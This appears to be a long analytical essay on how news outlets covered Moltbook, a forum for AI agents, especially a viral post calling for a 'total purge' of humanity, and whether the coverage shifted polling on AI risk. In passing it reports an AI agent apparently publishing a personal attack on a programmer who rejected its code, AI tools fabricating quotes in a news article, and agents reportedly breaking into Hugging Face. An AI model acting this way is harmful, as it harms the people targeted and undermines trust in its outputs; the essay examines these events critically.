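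Two tabloids gave the story some of its most alarming headlines. The New York Post's was "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall", which Brown quoted in Reason on 2 February to dispute it. Metro, a free British newspaper, put the story on its front page the next day. Nerlich, the linguist who collected Moltbook metaphors, recorded the wording. Under the main headline, "Computer says no, no, no!", Metro described machines complaining that people used them as slaves and deciding it was time they "rose up and deleted them". Its online headline was "AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction' on their own social media platform". None of these headlines contains a caveat, but Tomorrow's Papers, a website that summarises British front pages, mentioned in its description of Metro's that other posts had rejected the idea of deleting humans.

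Some writers played down the plot in their own headlines. In *"Evil" AI bots plot "total human extinction" and the end of humanity*, published on the gaming and entertainment site Dexerto on 2 February, Gwilliam (2026) wrote near the top that one agent had "decided to roleplay something far darker", and later called the post "edgy AI fanfiction". In *AI bots are plotting 'total human extinction'*, on the car site Supercar Blondie, Davidson (2026) told readers almost at once that the reality was "far less apocalyptic than it sounds". Neither writer mentioned that a person might have written the manifesto. Davidson wrote that every account belonged to an AI agent "rather than a person", which was how the site was supposed to work. She also wrote that attackers could have used exposed keys to hijack agents, but treated this as a security problem and not as a reason to doubt who wrote the posts.

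Other reports included a caveat, but most placed it late. In his article for Futurism, Landymore introduced the manifesto in the fifth paragraph and waited until the ninth of eleven to write that "some, and perhaps many" of the posts were not purely the work of AI models. *AI agents just launched their own social media platform*, on the entertainment news site We Got This Covered, had the caveat in its last paragraph. NPR's story, which Michigan Public (2026) carried on 4 February, had a neutral headline and did not quote the manifesto. Its fifteenth paragraph explained that people can prompt bots to say certain things. The Express Tribune placed a weak caveat before the manifesto, saying it was unclear how many people were behind the accounts, which concerns the size of the forum more than who wrote a particular post.

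Three reports raised doubts about who wrote the posts from the start. Live Science put them in its headline, and Brown's first sentence described a post as "purportedly from an AI agent". Huamani opened the Associated Press article by telling readers that no humans could join, "unless you can hijack the site and roleplay as AI".

| Report | Date (2026) | Wording of the headline | Uses the manifesto's words? | Where the provenance caveat stands |
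|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Express Tribune | 31 January or soon after | "publish manifesto on humanity" | Yes | Later in the text, about accounts in general |
| New York Post | By 2 February | "Bots are plotting humanity's downfall" | Yes | Not in the headline |
| Entrepreneur (Small) | 2 February | "They're Plotting Against Humans" | Yes | Nowhere |
| Dexerto (Gwilliam) | 2 February | "plot 'total human extinction'" | Yes | Nowhere, but calls the post role-play |
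| Live Science | 2 February | "some experts say it's a hoax" | Yes | Headline and opening |
| Reason (Brown) | 2 February | "AI Isn't Plotting Humanity's Downfall" | No | Opening and throughout |
| Metro (Nerlich) | 3 February | "Bots moan about humans in chat group" | Yes | Not in the headlines |
| NPR | 4 February | "it's just for AI bots" | No | Later in the text |
| Supercar Blondie (Davidson) | 5 February | "plotting 'total human extinction'" | Yes | Nowhere, but explains imitation early |
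| Associated Press (Huamani) | 6 February | Differed between outlets | No | Opening |
| Futurism (Landymore) | Early February | "Starts Plotting Against Humans" | Yes | Later in the text |
| We Got This Covered | Early February | "deeply disturbing" | Yes | Last paragraph |

All three reports that didn't quote the manifesto included a caveat about who wrote the posts, compared with at least four of the nine that did quote it. Twelve reports are too few to establish a pattern, but one would be plausible, because a writer who doubted that machines wrote the posts had less reason to build a story around the most lurid of them.

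### One article under opposite headlines

Two outlets ran the same Associated Press article under very different headlines. The Nashua Telegraph, a New Hampshire newspaper, printed it on 7 February as Associated Press' *Security concerns and skepticism are bursting the bubble of Moltbook* (2026). Fortune had published it the previous afternoon under a headline that included the words "agents start their own religion and plot to overthrow humans".

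The article does not support Fortune's headline. Huamani mentioned posts about "overthrowing" humans, with the word in quotation marks, but didn't write that any agent was plotting. One section of the article has the heading "Skynet is not here, experts say". Gal Nagli of the security firm Wiz told Huamani there was no way to verify whether a post came from an agent or a person posing as one.

Fortune's reporters had been sceptical all week. On 2 February, Fortune (2026) called the site "mostly just a hall of mirrors". Early the next morning, Nolan wrote in the magazine that conversations about plotting human extinction appeared to be "largely fake". About six hours later, the magazine published Kahn's criticism of other outlets for their "breathless headlines about the coming robot rebellion". Three days after that, Fortune ran the headline about a plot to overthrow humans, evidently without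 taking into account the doubts it had already published.

The Altoona Mirror, a Pennsylvania newspaper, ran a shorter version of the article under a sceptical headline, *Bubble bursting on AI social site*, and a subheading about "security concerns". But it cut the section that described those concerns, including Wiz's discovery that an outsider could pose as any agent and edit any post. It kept the opening remark about people role-playing as AI and Harlan Stewart's view that the content was a mixture of human and AI writing. Despite the headlines, readers of the full article at Fortune would have learned more reasons to doubt the posts than readers of the Mirror's version.

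### What Fortune left out of Live Science's headline

Kahn's main example of a breathless headline was "A social network for AI threatens a 'total purge' of humanity". He attributed it to "one normally sober science website" without naming Live Science. He left out the opening question, "What is Moltbook?", and the ending, "but some experts say it's a hoax", which are both in the headline on the Live Science page.

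A copy of the Live Science page stored at 21:24 UTC on 2 February already has the full headline, including the doubt. Fortune published Kahn's article about 20 hours later, so Live Science did not add the doubt in response to his criticism. Kahn may have seen an earlier version of the headline, or a shortened one in a search result or on social media, but his article still gave readers a misleading impression of it.

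He still had a point about the part of the headline he quoted. It presents the threat as coming from the whole network, when the manifesto came from one account. It also states the threat as fact but attributes the doubt to "some experts". Someone who glances at the headline may remember the purge and forget the rest. The article's first paragraph is more careful, describing the uprising as "viral claims" and saying that experts are unconvinced.

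The headline's suggestion of a hoax is also poorly supported, since no one named in the article calls Moltbook one. Stewart said that "a lot of the Moltbook stuff is fake", and the YouTuber Veronica Hylak concluded that people probably made many of the most sensational posts. Both claims are about individual posts, whereas an "elaborate marketing hoax", a phrase the article doesn't attribute to anyone in particular, would require the people behind the site to have planned the deception.

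Some reports that debunked the posts were also too certain about who wrote them. On 2 February, Fortune reported that Wiz had found "the vast majority" of the agents "were not autonomous at all", but Wiz's count of 17,000 owners could not establish this.

### How doubt got lost

The manifesto was one post by a single account, but the New York Post, Dexerto, Metro and Supercar Blondie all wrote in their headlines of "bots" plotting. The plural makes the post sound like a plan that several agents had agreed on, which is harder for a reader to dismiss as trolling than a post by one account called "evil".

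Other doubts disappeared because outlets rewrote one another's stories. Gwilliam credited the New York Post for the manifesto, and We Got This Covered credited The Sun. Fanatical Futurist's *Alarm grows as a social network built for AI starts plotting* (2026) is a near-copy of Landymore's Futurism article. A credit to another newspaper shows only where the writer found the post, and quoting the post accurately does not establish who wrote it. Neither Gwilliam nor We Got This Covered reported trying to contact the account's owner.

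We Got This Covered wrote that "some experts" thought the alarming posts might be "humans posting through the backend". That phrase matches a remark on X by @KookCapitalLLC, the anonymous user who had directed a bot to publish a plan to overthrow humanity. If the phrase came from there, the site attributed one user's remark to several experts. It also quoted a named expert, Petar Radanliev of the University of Oxford, who said that people were observing "automated coordination, not self-directed decision-making".

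Basic errors suggest that some outlets checked little before publishing. We Got This Covered reported in its headline that AI agents had launched Moltbook, but its text credits Schlicht, "a human developer and entrepreneur". The Standard wrongly named Peter Steinberger, who wrote OpenClaw, as Moltbook's creator. In *AI uses own social media platform to complain about humans*, published on 1 February, LADbible wrote that the site had "over a million human users", although the forum is only for AI agents. An outlet that makes this mistake is unlikely to be careful about who wrote a particular post.

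The style of the liveliest reports left little room for doubt about who wrote the posts. IBTimes UK's *Your AI Assistant Hates You* asked readers to imagine a digital assistant screaming about how much it loathed their requests, and said this had gone from "a paranoid fantasy to a stark reality". Metro also reported posts as if they were interviews. Nerlich quotes its 3 February story about an account named 12Black, which had posted "Just read about myself in the tech news" and called the experience strange. Metro described 12Black as an AI agent and reported that others "felt the same". By then, posts on Moltbook were responding to news coverage of the forum, and newspapers could report those posts as further signs of machine self-awareness.

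#### Upvotes as a measure of agreement

The manifesto's high score made it look like a shared opinion. *Artificial intelligences now have their own social network*, by the local radio station Central FM, quoted "one highly-upvoted post". We Got This Covered reported more than 111,380 upvotes "from other AI agents on the platform". Riegler and Gautam had recorded 65,306 on 31 January, so a reader who saw both figures might have concluded that support had grown by about 70% within days.

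At best, the score showed how many accounts had voted, and one person could create many accounts. Nagli told Nolan that he had been able to register a million agents in minutes. Wiz found an average of 88 accounts per owner, so fewer than 1,300 people with that many accounts each could have cast all 111,380 votes. The Institute for Security and Technology later warned that a few operators could "inflate a seemingly independent population" in this way. We Got This Covered presented the votes as the agents' own, then several paragraphs later reported Nagli's suspicion that 500,000 accounts came from a single source.

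The totals are also hard to reconcile with later data. *Form Without Function* examined more than 1.3 million posts and found that more than half had no upvotes and that the highest score was 7,858. The figure in We Got This Covered is 14 times that. Either the study's data lacks the manifesto, or the site's totals changed between the first reports and the study's data collection. Alexander had noted a discrepancy on Astral Codex Ten within days of the launch. The agent Eudaemon_0 was campaigning against other agents that upvoted posts automatically, but Alexander could see only one or two upvotes on each post and wondered whether Eudaemon_0 was hallucinating.

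The Express Tribune handled the votes better than most outlets. It pointed out that the post had drawn little discussion and that most registered agents seemed to be passive. Both points gave readers a reason to question the score, even without an explanation of how someone might have inflated it.

#### Replies that mocked the manifesto

Small and The Standard quoted the manifesto without any of the replies, which made it look as if the other agents had accepted it. Many of the replies were hostile or mocking. Gwilliam quoted one that accused the account of "roleplaying as a terminator just to feel relevant", and mentioned a few that praised the idea. We Got This Covered gave the replies their own section. An account called profwhiskers defended humanity with a list of achievements that included music, mathematics and the domestication of cats. Another account refused to discuss the post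 because it called for genocide.

These replies made the story less frightening, but it was no clearer who wrote them than who wrote the manifesto. We Got This Covered presented them as the agents' own opinions, under the heading "Not all AI agents agree with the anti-human messages". An owner could order an agent to defend humanity as easily as to threaten it. A report that quoted both sides gave a fairer picture of the thread, but it still needed to say that people might have directed the posts on either side.

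### In defence of the coverage

Editors had good reasons to publish the story. The manifesto existed, its displayed score was high, and well-known people had reacted to it publicly. Landymore's headline that alarm was growing was true whoever had written the posts. Reporters could not have identified the author before their deadlines, since even researchers who spent weeks on the question failed to.

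Seven of the twelve reports include a caveat somewhere about who wrote the posts, and both Dexerto and Supercar Blondie discouraged readers from taking the threat seriously. Other outlets tried to correct the panic almost as soon as it began. On 2 February, Tech Brew raised the possibility of coordinated spam or human nudging. The Next Web's *When the machines started talking to each other* treated the site's description of itself as "an audacious claim". Anyone who finished several articles that week would probably have learned that people could be behind the posts.

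Metro's front page was also partly a joke, since "Computer says no" is a catchphrase from the British television comedy *Little Britain*. *Journalism History for Tuesday 3rd February 2026* (2026), a review of the day's papers from the Chartered Institute of Journalists, placed the story among the lighter news and called it "a blend of humour and tech anxiety". The review was produced with help from ChatGPT and Gemini, so it is not strong evidence of how people read the page, but the wording makes the joke plain enough. The online headline about "total human extinction" had no such joke to show readers how seriously to take it.

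This defence justifies reporting the manifesto, but not leaving out that its author was unknown. Reporters could have said so in one sentence, and a headline can hint at the doubt too. The headline on Baxter's article in The Independent asked whether the bots were about to take over or whether it was all "a sci-fi nothingburger". The more likely reason for leaving out the caveat is that an extinction plan is less newsworthy if anyone with a Moltbook key could have posted it.

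A missing caveat is also harder to excuse in later reports. LADbible published on 1 February, when the evidence of human involvement was still thin and scattered. By the time Davidson's article appeared on 5 February, Wiz, Stewart and a Wired reporter had all published evidence that people could be behind the posts.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Later in February, journalists reported on another hostile text that apparently came from an AI agent, this one aimed at a real person. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer programmer, had rejected code from an account called MJ Rathbun. 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* reports that the account had been searching GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code, for bugs to fix. A blog post then accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping" and attacked him personally. According to a commentary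 excerpted in Ground News' *Ars Technica's AI Reporter Apologizes For Mistakenly Publishing Fake AI-Generated Quotes*, the agent deleted the post after a backlash and published an apology.

The technology site Ars Technica covered the incident on Friday 13 February, under a headline, quoted by MediaPost, about an AI agent that "published a hit piece on someone by name" when its code was turned down. The article attributed quotations to Shambaugh that he had never written or said. He pointed this out on his blog, in a passage reproduced in Pixel Envy's *An Ars Technica Reporter Blamed A.I. Tools for Fabricating Quotes*, adding that Ars had not contacted him and that the quotations "appear to be AI hallucinations themselves".

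Ars retracted the whole article. In Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026), dated 15 February, editor-in-chief Ken Fisher admitted that an AI tool had generated the quotations and called their publication "a serious failure of our standards". He wrote that the site had for years covered the risks of relying too much on AI tools and had a written policy that reflected them. A review of recent work had found no other cases. Reports disagree about when the article came down. MediaPost dates the retraction notice to the Friday, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* reports that the site removed the article two days after publication.

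The site later fired Benj Edwards, the senior AI reporter who had co-written the article. OECD's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter After AI-Generated Fabricated Quotes Published* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists the tools involved as ChatGPT and an experimental tool based on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. TheWrap reported that Edwards acknowledged on Bluesky the irony of "an AI reporter being tripped up by AI hallucination".

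Fisher's note addressed who had written the quotations, but not who was responsible for the attack on Shambaugh, which is closer to the question about the purge manifesto. An agent might have decided to write the blog post after the rejection, or its owner might have told it to. Reports of the retraction handled this uncertainty differently. TheWrap referred to "an AI agent that generated a hit piece" without qualification. Futurism hedged, writing that an agent had "seemingly published" one. The commentary in Ground News was the most cautious, arguing that the story was so extraordinary that it was "irresponsible to take it at face value".

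The false quotations came to light quickly because Shambaugh knew what he had said and could publicly correct them. No one with similar knowledge came forward about the manifesto. An outlet that attributed it to a machine faced little risk that the real author would ask for a correction, since a person who had written it as a joke or a stunt had good reason to enjoy the coverage.

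## Whether the coverage changed what people think about AI risk

There is no good evidence that the Moltbook stories made people more or less afraid of AI. Several polls found Americans more worried about AI in 2026 than in 2025, but worry about extinction was already growing before the forum opened, and bigger events came after it. No pollster appears to have published a survey with a question about Moltbook. The existing polls could easily have missed a small effect.

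### Three claims and what they predict

One claim is that alarming headlines made people more afraid of AI. Fortune, for example, ran its copy of Huamani's article under a headline about agents that "plot to overthrow humans". If the claim is true, worry about extinction or loss of control should have risen in February, and by more than worry about jobs, which the stories barely mentioned.

Another claim is that Moltbook was a false alarm that made real warnings easier to dismiss. People who learned that marketers were behind some of the viral posts might be slower to believe the next report of a dangerous agent. If so, when an agent later did real damage, people who remembered Moltbook would doubt the news more than others did.

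The last claim is that the episode had no lasting effect on public opinion. If so, earlier trends should have continued, and few people should mention rebellious agents when pollsters ask open-ended questions about AI.

Polls could miss an effect of the coverage because the stories could have frightened some people and made others cynical. If the two groups were about the same size, the average opinion would stay the same. A pollster could compare people who had heard of Moltbook with people who hadn't, but people who follow AI news probably already had different opinions about AI.

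### How many people noticed

Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 187* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults from 17 to 23 February, about three weeks after screenshots of the purge manifesto began to spread. When asked what type of AI came to mind first, 29% named chatbots, the most common answer, and 8% mentioned robots or science fiction. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned AI agents, or about 25 people at most.

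*Americans and AI 2026*, Pew's report on the survey (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), gives *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as examples of the science fiction answers. People had compared Moltbook to the same films, but Pew had never asked this question before, so the 8% may be no higher than usual. The question could also miss an effect of the coverage, since someone who had just read about bots plotting on a forum might still think of ChatGPT first.

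General awareness of AI hardly changed. In Pew Research Center's February survey, 48% of adults had heard or read a lot about AI, compared with 47% in June 2025. Pew dropped a definition of AI from the question between the two surveys, so the one-point difference means very little.

The polling firm Change Research surveyed 1,741 voters from 5 to 18 February, while the story was still fresh. For *Americans Feel AI's Impact and Worry About the Future* (2026), it asked them to describe in their own words how AI would change things over the next five years. About one in five of those who answered mentioned lost jobs or wealth going to the owners of the technology. Misinformation and the decline of human skills were the next most common worries. The report includes a section on the environment, which dozens of people mentioned, but no answers about agents turning on people. Some voters may have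 given such answers, but probably not many.

In the same survey, Change Research found that 68% of voters had never heard of Claude, the model behind many of Moltbook's agents, which suggests that news about AI companies doesn't reach most voters. People can remember a headline about murderous bots without knowing which model they run on, but anyone who followed the episode closely would probably have come across the name.

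YouScan, which sells software for tracking social media, described Americans as "really anxious and polarized" about Moltbook, and people elsewhere as more interested in it as a technical experiment. It also classified 87% of all mentions as neutral. The data cover only people who chose to write about Moltbook, and software may count a frightening headline as neutral if the person sharing it adds no comment.

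### Fear of extinction

The most useful series of polls comes from YouGov, which has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. In a 2023 poll of 20,810 adults, YouGov found that 46% were very or somewhat concerned. When YouGov (2023) asked again that November, 43% were. The share had dropped to 36% by the end of 2024, according to the trade site MarketingProfs, and then began to rise. Later in 2025, YouGov reported that more people were concerned than in March.

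Higher concern about AI risk in 2026 would not by itself show that Moltbook frightened anyone. The increase would also have to speed up around February, and no published survey asked the same question close enough before and after the episode to check this.

The nearest substitute for a direct measure is YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026), a survey of 2,177 adult citizens between 18 February and 1 March. It asked about the possibility that "a technology", rather than AI specifically, will end the human race. In its write-up, YouGov reported that 41% were concerned.

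The questions were worded differently, so the results cannot be compared directly. But anyone who fears that AI will end humanity should also fear that some technology will, so concern about AI alone should have been 41% or lower. That would put it below both 2023 readings, less than a month after the manifesto appeared. People do not always answer so logically, and a specific danger can seem more worrying than the broad category it belongs to. Still, the result shows no sign of a large rise in fear.

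By September, concern had grown since 2023 among liberals but not conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals who were concerned had risen from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives had barely changed, from 45% to 44%. Moltbook is unlikely to explain this split, since the New York Post and The Daily Wire, which both have many conservative readers, had covered the story prominently. However, overall concern was much lower at the end of 2024, so conservatives may have become less worried and then more worried again, which a comparison of only two dates would not show.

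Other pollsters asked about extinction in 2026, with very different results:

| Pollster | Date | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | 2023 | How concerned they are that AI will end the human race | 46% concerned |
| YouGov | November 2023 | The same | 43% concerned |
| YouGov, reported by MarketingProfs | November to December 2024 | The same | 36% concerned |
| YouGov | February to March 2026 | How concerned they are that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% concerned |
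| The Argument | May to June 2026 | Whether humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% of voters said it was likely |
| Politico | September 2026 | How likely it is that advanced AI could destroy humanity | About two thirds saw at least a "moderate" chance |
| Quinnipiac University | September 2026 | How concerned they are that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% concerned |

Differences between the polls' questions probably explain most of the apparent near-tripling in fear of extinction between June and September in the 2026 rows. People can be "somewhat concerned" about a possible threat without thinking extinction is likely, and respondents could interpret a "moderate" chance in very different ways. Comparing different pollsters' results from before and after the Moltbook coverage could therefore suggest an effect that didn't exist.

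The magazine The Argument also found that fear of extinction from AI can have little influence on which issues people care about most. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports that only 6% of the 3,008 voters surveyed named AI as one of their two top issues. A quarter of all the voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but did not name it as a top issue.

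Few pollsters asked about machines deciding on their own to attack people, which is what the manifesto described. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, asked respondents whether they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous agents, and 52% chose the first and 33% the second. Without an earlier reading, there is no way to know whether Moltbook increased the second share.

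### Jobs, everyday harm and trust

Pollsters have much better before-and-after data from questions about jobs and trust. The answers are a poor test of whether the coverage made people fear an uprising, but they can show whether people turned against AI more generally.

| Pollster | Answer | Before Moltbook | After Moltbook |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University | AI will do more harm than good in daily life | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
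| Quinnipiac University | AI will reduce job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |
| Gallup | AI does more harm than good | 31% (2025) | 39% (2026) |
| Gallup | AI will reduce the number of US jobs within ten years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
| Gallup | Trust businesses "some" or "a lot" to use AI responsibly | 31% (2025) | 27% (2026) |
| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI | 62% (August 2024) | 67% (February 2026) |
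| Pew Research Center | Little or no confidence in companies to use AI responsibly | 59% (August 2024) | 59% (February 2026) |

The largest changes in opinion are in Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which polled 1,397 adults between 19 and 23 March. But those changes happened over 11 months, and Moltbook had existed for less than two of them. Worry about work is also a more natural explanation than Moltbook. Among employed people, the share concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21% to 30%, and none of the alarming posts was about replacing office workers.

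YouGov's polls cover a shorter period. YouGov (2026) interviewed Americans from 13 to 16 February, ten days after Metro put the bots on its front page, and repeated questions it had asked in September 2025. It found no significant change in how people expected AI to affect the economy or the number of jobs. In February, 63% expected fewer jobs, compared with 64% in YouGov's *AI* (2026), which ended on 2 April. If the coverage had turned many people against AI in general, these answers would probably have become more pessimistic. They may have stayed steady because most of the increase Quinnipiac found came before September, though the two pollsters also use different methods.

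Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that the share of people who think AI does more harm than good rose by eight points in a year. The share had been 40% in 2023 and fell before rising again, so comparing with only one earlier reading can be misleading. Young adults changed the most in the past year, with the share rising from 36% to 47% among people aged 18 to 29. They also became much more pessimistic about jobs.

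Two polls about the pace of AI also can't be used to measure a change in opinion. *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* (Draeger, 2026) reports that 59% of people in a January Fox News poll thought AI was moving too quickly. In February, Pew Research Center found that 63% did. The four-point difference spans the relevant weeks, but Pew let people answer "not sure", and 16% did so, while almost everyone in the Fox News poll gave an opinion.

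The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked the same questions of 1,330 adults between 17 February and 20 March and 1,320 adults between 16 June and 19 July (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Both surveys came after the alarm over Moltbook, so they can't show whether Moltbook raised fear of AI, but they might show that fear fading. The share who expected AI to have a negative impact on the United States fell from 41.9% to 39.5%, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. Opposition to new local data centres rose by almost 12 points over the same months, so the surveys could detect a large shift in opinion.

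None of these questions reliably measures fear of extinction. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 53% of people expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, almost the same as in March. That same month, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported growing worry about the technology's risks. People can become more afraid of what AI might eventually do without changing their minds about how it will affect their daily lives. Unchanged answers about jobs in February therefore do not rule out a rise in apocalyptic fears.

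### Why polls could miss an effect

Suppose Annenberg had asked the same question about AI risk before and after the coverage, with samples of 1,330 and 1,320 people. If about half the public gave a particular answer, the standard error of the difference between the two surveys would be √(0.25/1,330 + 0.25/1,320), or about 1.94 percentage points. The 95% margin of error is 1.96 times that, about 3.8 points, and chance alone could produce a change smaller than this.

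The real margin is wider because pollsters weight their results to match the population in age, education and other traits, which makes the results less precise. The Annenberg Public Policy Center reports a design effect of 1.67, meaning the variance is 1.67 times what it would be in a simple random sample. The margin grows by the square root of that number, to about 4.9 points.

A real effect could be much smaller. If a fifth of adults saw the Moltbook stories and a tenth of those went from unconcerned to concerned, the national figure would rise by 0.2 × 0.1, or 2 points. Both fractions are guesses, since nobody measured how many people saw the stories, but they are not especially low. A pollster would need about 4,800 people in each survey to bring the margin of error on the difference between two surveys down to 2 points, or about 8,000 with Annenberg's design effect. Even with two surveys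 as large as Pew's, that margin would be about 2.3 points.

If a fifth of adults saw the stories, about a quarter of that group would have had to change their answer in the same direction to shift the overall result by 4.9 points. A poll that asked the right question at the right time would have detected an effect that large.

Interviewing the same people twice makes changes in opinion easier to detect, because researchers can compare each person's two answers. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did this with 1,241 people, which narrowed the margin of error for views on AI's expected impact from 4.8 points to 3.7, still too wide to detect a two-point change.

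Pew and Annenberg both began interviewing on 17 February, two weeks after most of the alarming headlines, so a scare that lasted ten days would already have passed. Pollsters usually break their results down by age or party, not by which stories people have read. Most surveys also show opinion at only one moment, and Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that comparable opinion data on AI over many years is rare.

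### What experiments on AI warnings found

An experiment avoids some of these problems because the researchers know who saw the message. The experiment closest in time to Moltbook took place at Harvard University on 11 March 2026, at a public event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its co-author Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for about 13 minutes on why advanced AI could cause human extinction. The physicist Greg Kestin then raised counterarguments and asked him other questions for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

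*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed attendees before and after the event on how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate rose from 50% to 70%.

That jump makes the change look bigger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and the researchers used the middle of each range as its value. The median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%, which counts as 20 points even if people's views changed only slightly. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 gave a higher one and six gave a lower one.

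People who knew little about AI risk changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered it. This somewhat supports the idea that Moltbook could have frightened people, because many of those who saw a tabloid headline about Moltbook were probably new to arguments about AI and extinction.

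In most other ways, the event was a poor model of the Moltbook coverage. The audience had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and was already worried. For comparison, Kestin and Soares note that AI researchers gave a median of 5% on a similar question in 2023. The Harvard audience also heard an hour of argument from a named expert, while people who saw the headlines got a few lines from an account called "evil". The study had no comparison group, and Soares was studying the effect of his own talk. People answered the second survey straight after the talk, when they may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted.

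Experiments with news headlines come closer to what newspaper readers saw. In 2025, before Moltbook existed, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich published *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. It reports three online experiments in which a total of 10,800 participants saw headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but not less concerned about immediate harms, which worried participants much more in every case.

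This result counts against security researchers' fear that the Moltbook spectacle was distracting people from the danger of giving agents access to private accounts. If people responded to the Moltbook headlines as they did in the experiment, talk of extinction would have given them a new worry without reducing their concern about more practical risks. But the study measured concern rather than attention, and stories about plotting bots can take news space from stories about leaked passwords even if readers are able to worry about both.

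The experiment also shows that headlines alone can raise concern, at least briefly. Moltbook's effect was probably weaker than the study's, because participants had to look at the headlines and newspaper readers can skip them. Many of the Moltbook stories were also partly jokes, and within days people could read that humans might have written the posts. Neither experiment tested how people react when they see a frightening story and are then told it is doubtful, so neither can show whether a false alarm makes people less likely to believe the next warning.

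### Whether Moltbook made later warnings less believable

The false-alarm worry was first seriously tested in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. This was an actual attack by agents, not just a threat posted by an account. If Moltbook had led people to assume that stories about dangerous agents are fake, some of them should have doubted the reports of this break-in.

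It is unclear how often reporters or officials brought up Moltbook after the break-in, or whether anyone doubted the break-in because of Moltbook. A count of mentions would also be hard to interpret, because a writer might cite Moltbook either as an early warning that people had ignored or as a reason to wait for more evidence. Only the second use would support the false-alarm claim.

Polls from two months later suggest, though only indirectly, that people were still paying attention to warnings about AI. Quinnipiac University introduced its September results by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents". It found that 73% of people were concerned about human survival and 86% wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

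The most relevant figure comes from the Politico poll of more than 2,000 adults. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. There is no earlier figure to compare this with. The question was also about executives' motives, whereas Moltbook gave people more reason to distrust anonymous screenshots and the newspapers that repeated them.

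Landymore concluded that the public was largely "buying what AI leaders are saying". This probably overstates the leaders' influence. In the same month, Quinnipiac University found that 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the people who run AI companies. Many people seem to fear AI even though they distrust those warning about it. If so, one exposed fake may damage the credibility of later warnings less than the false-alarm claim implies.

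The 2017 scare over Facebook's negotiating bots suggests the same. Researchers publicly corrected that story within days, but Moltbook still frightened many people nine years later. Most of them had probably forgotten the earlier story or never heard of it, and the same may already be true of Moltbook.

None of this excludes a smaller effect. Concern might have risen even further by September without Moltbook, and a poll can't show what people would have thought then. The September results can't show that the forum made people more afraid either, because other events since, including the break-in, could also have raised concern. Landymore, who had also written Futurism's alarmed article about Moltbook, did not mention the forum when he described the public mood that month. He pointed to an Anthropic researcher who had quit and accused the company of "gambling with our lives", and to a call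 by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, for the leading American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down. In Britain, YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* likewise linked its findings to a series of warnings that week.
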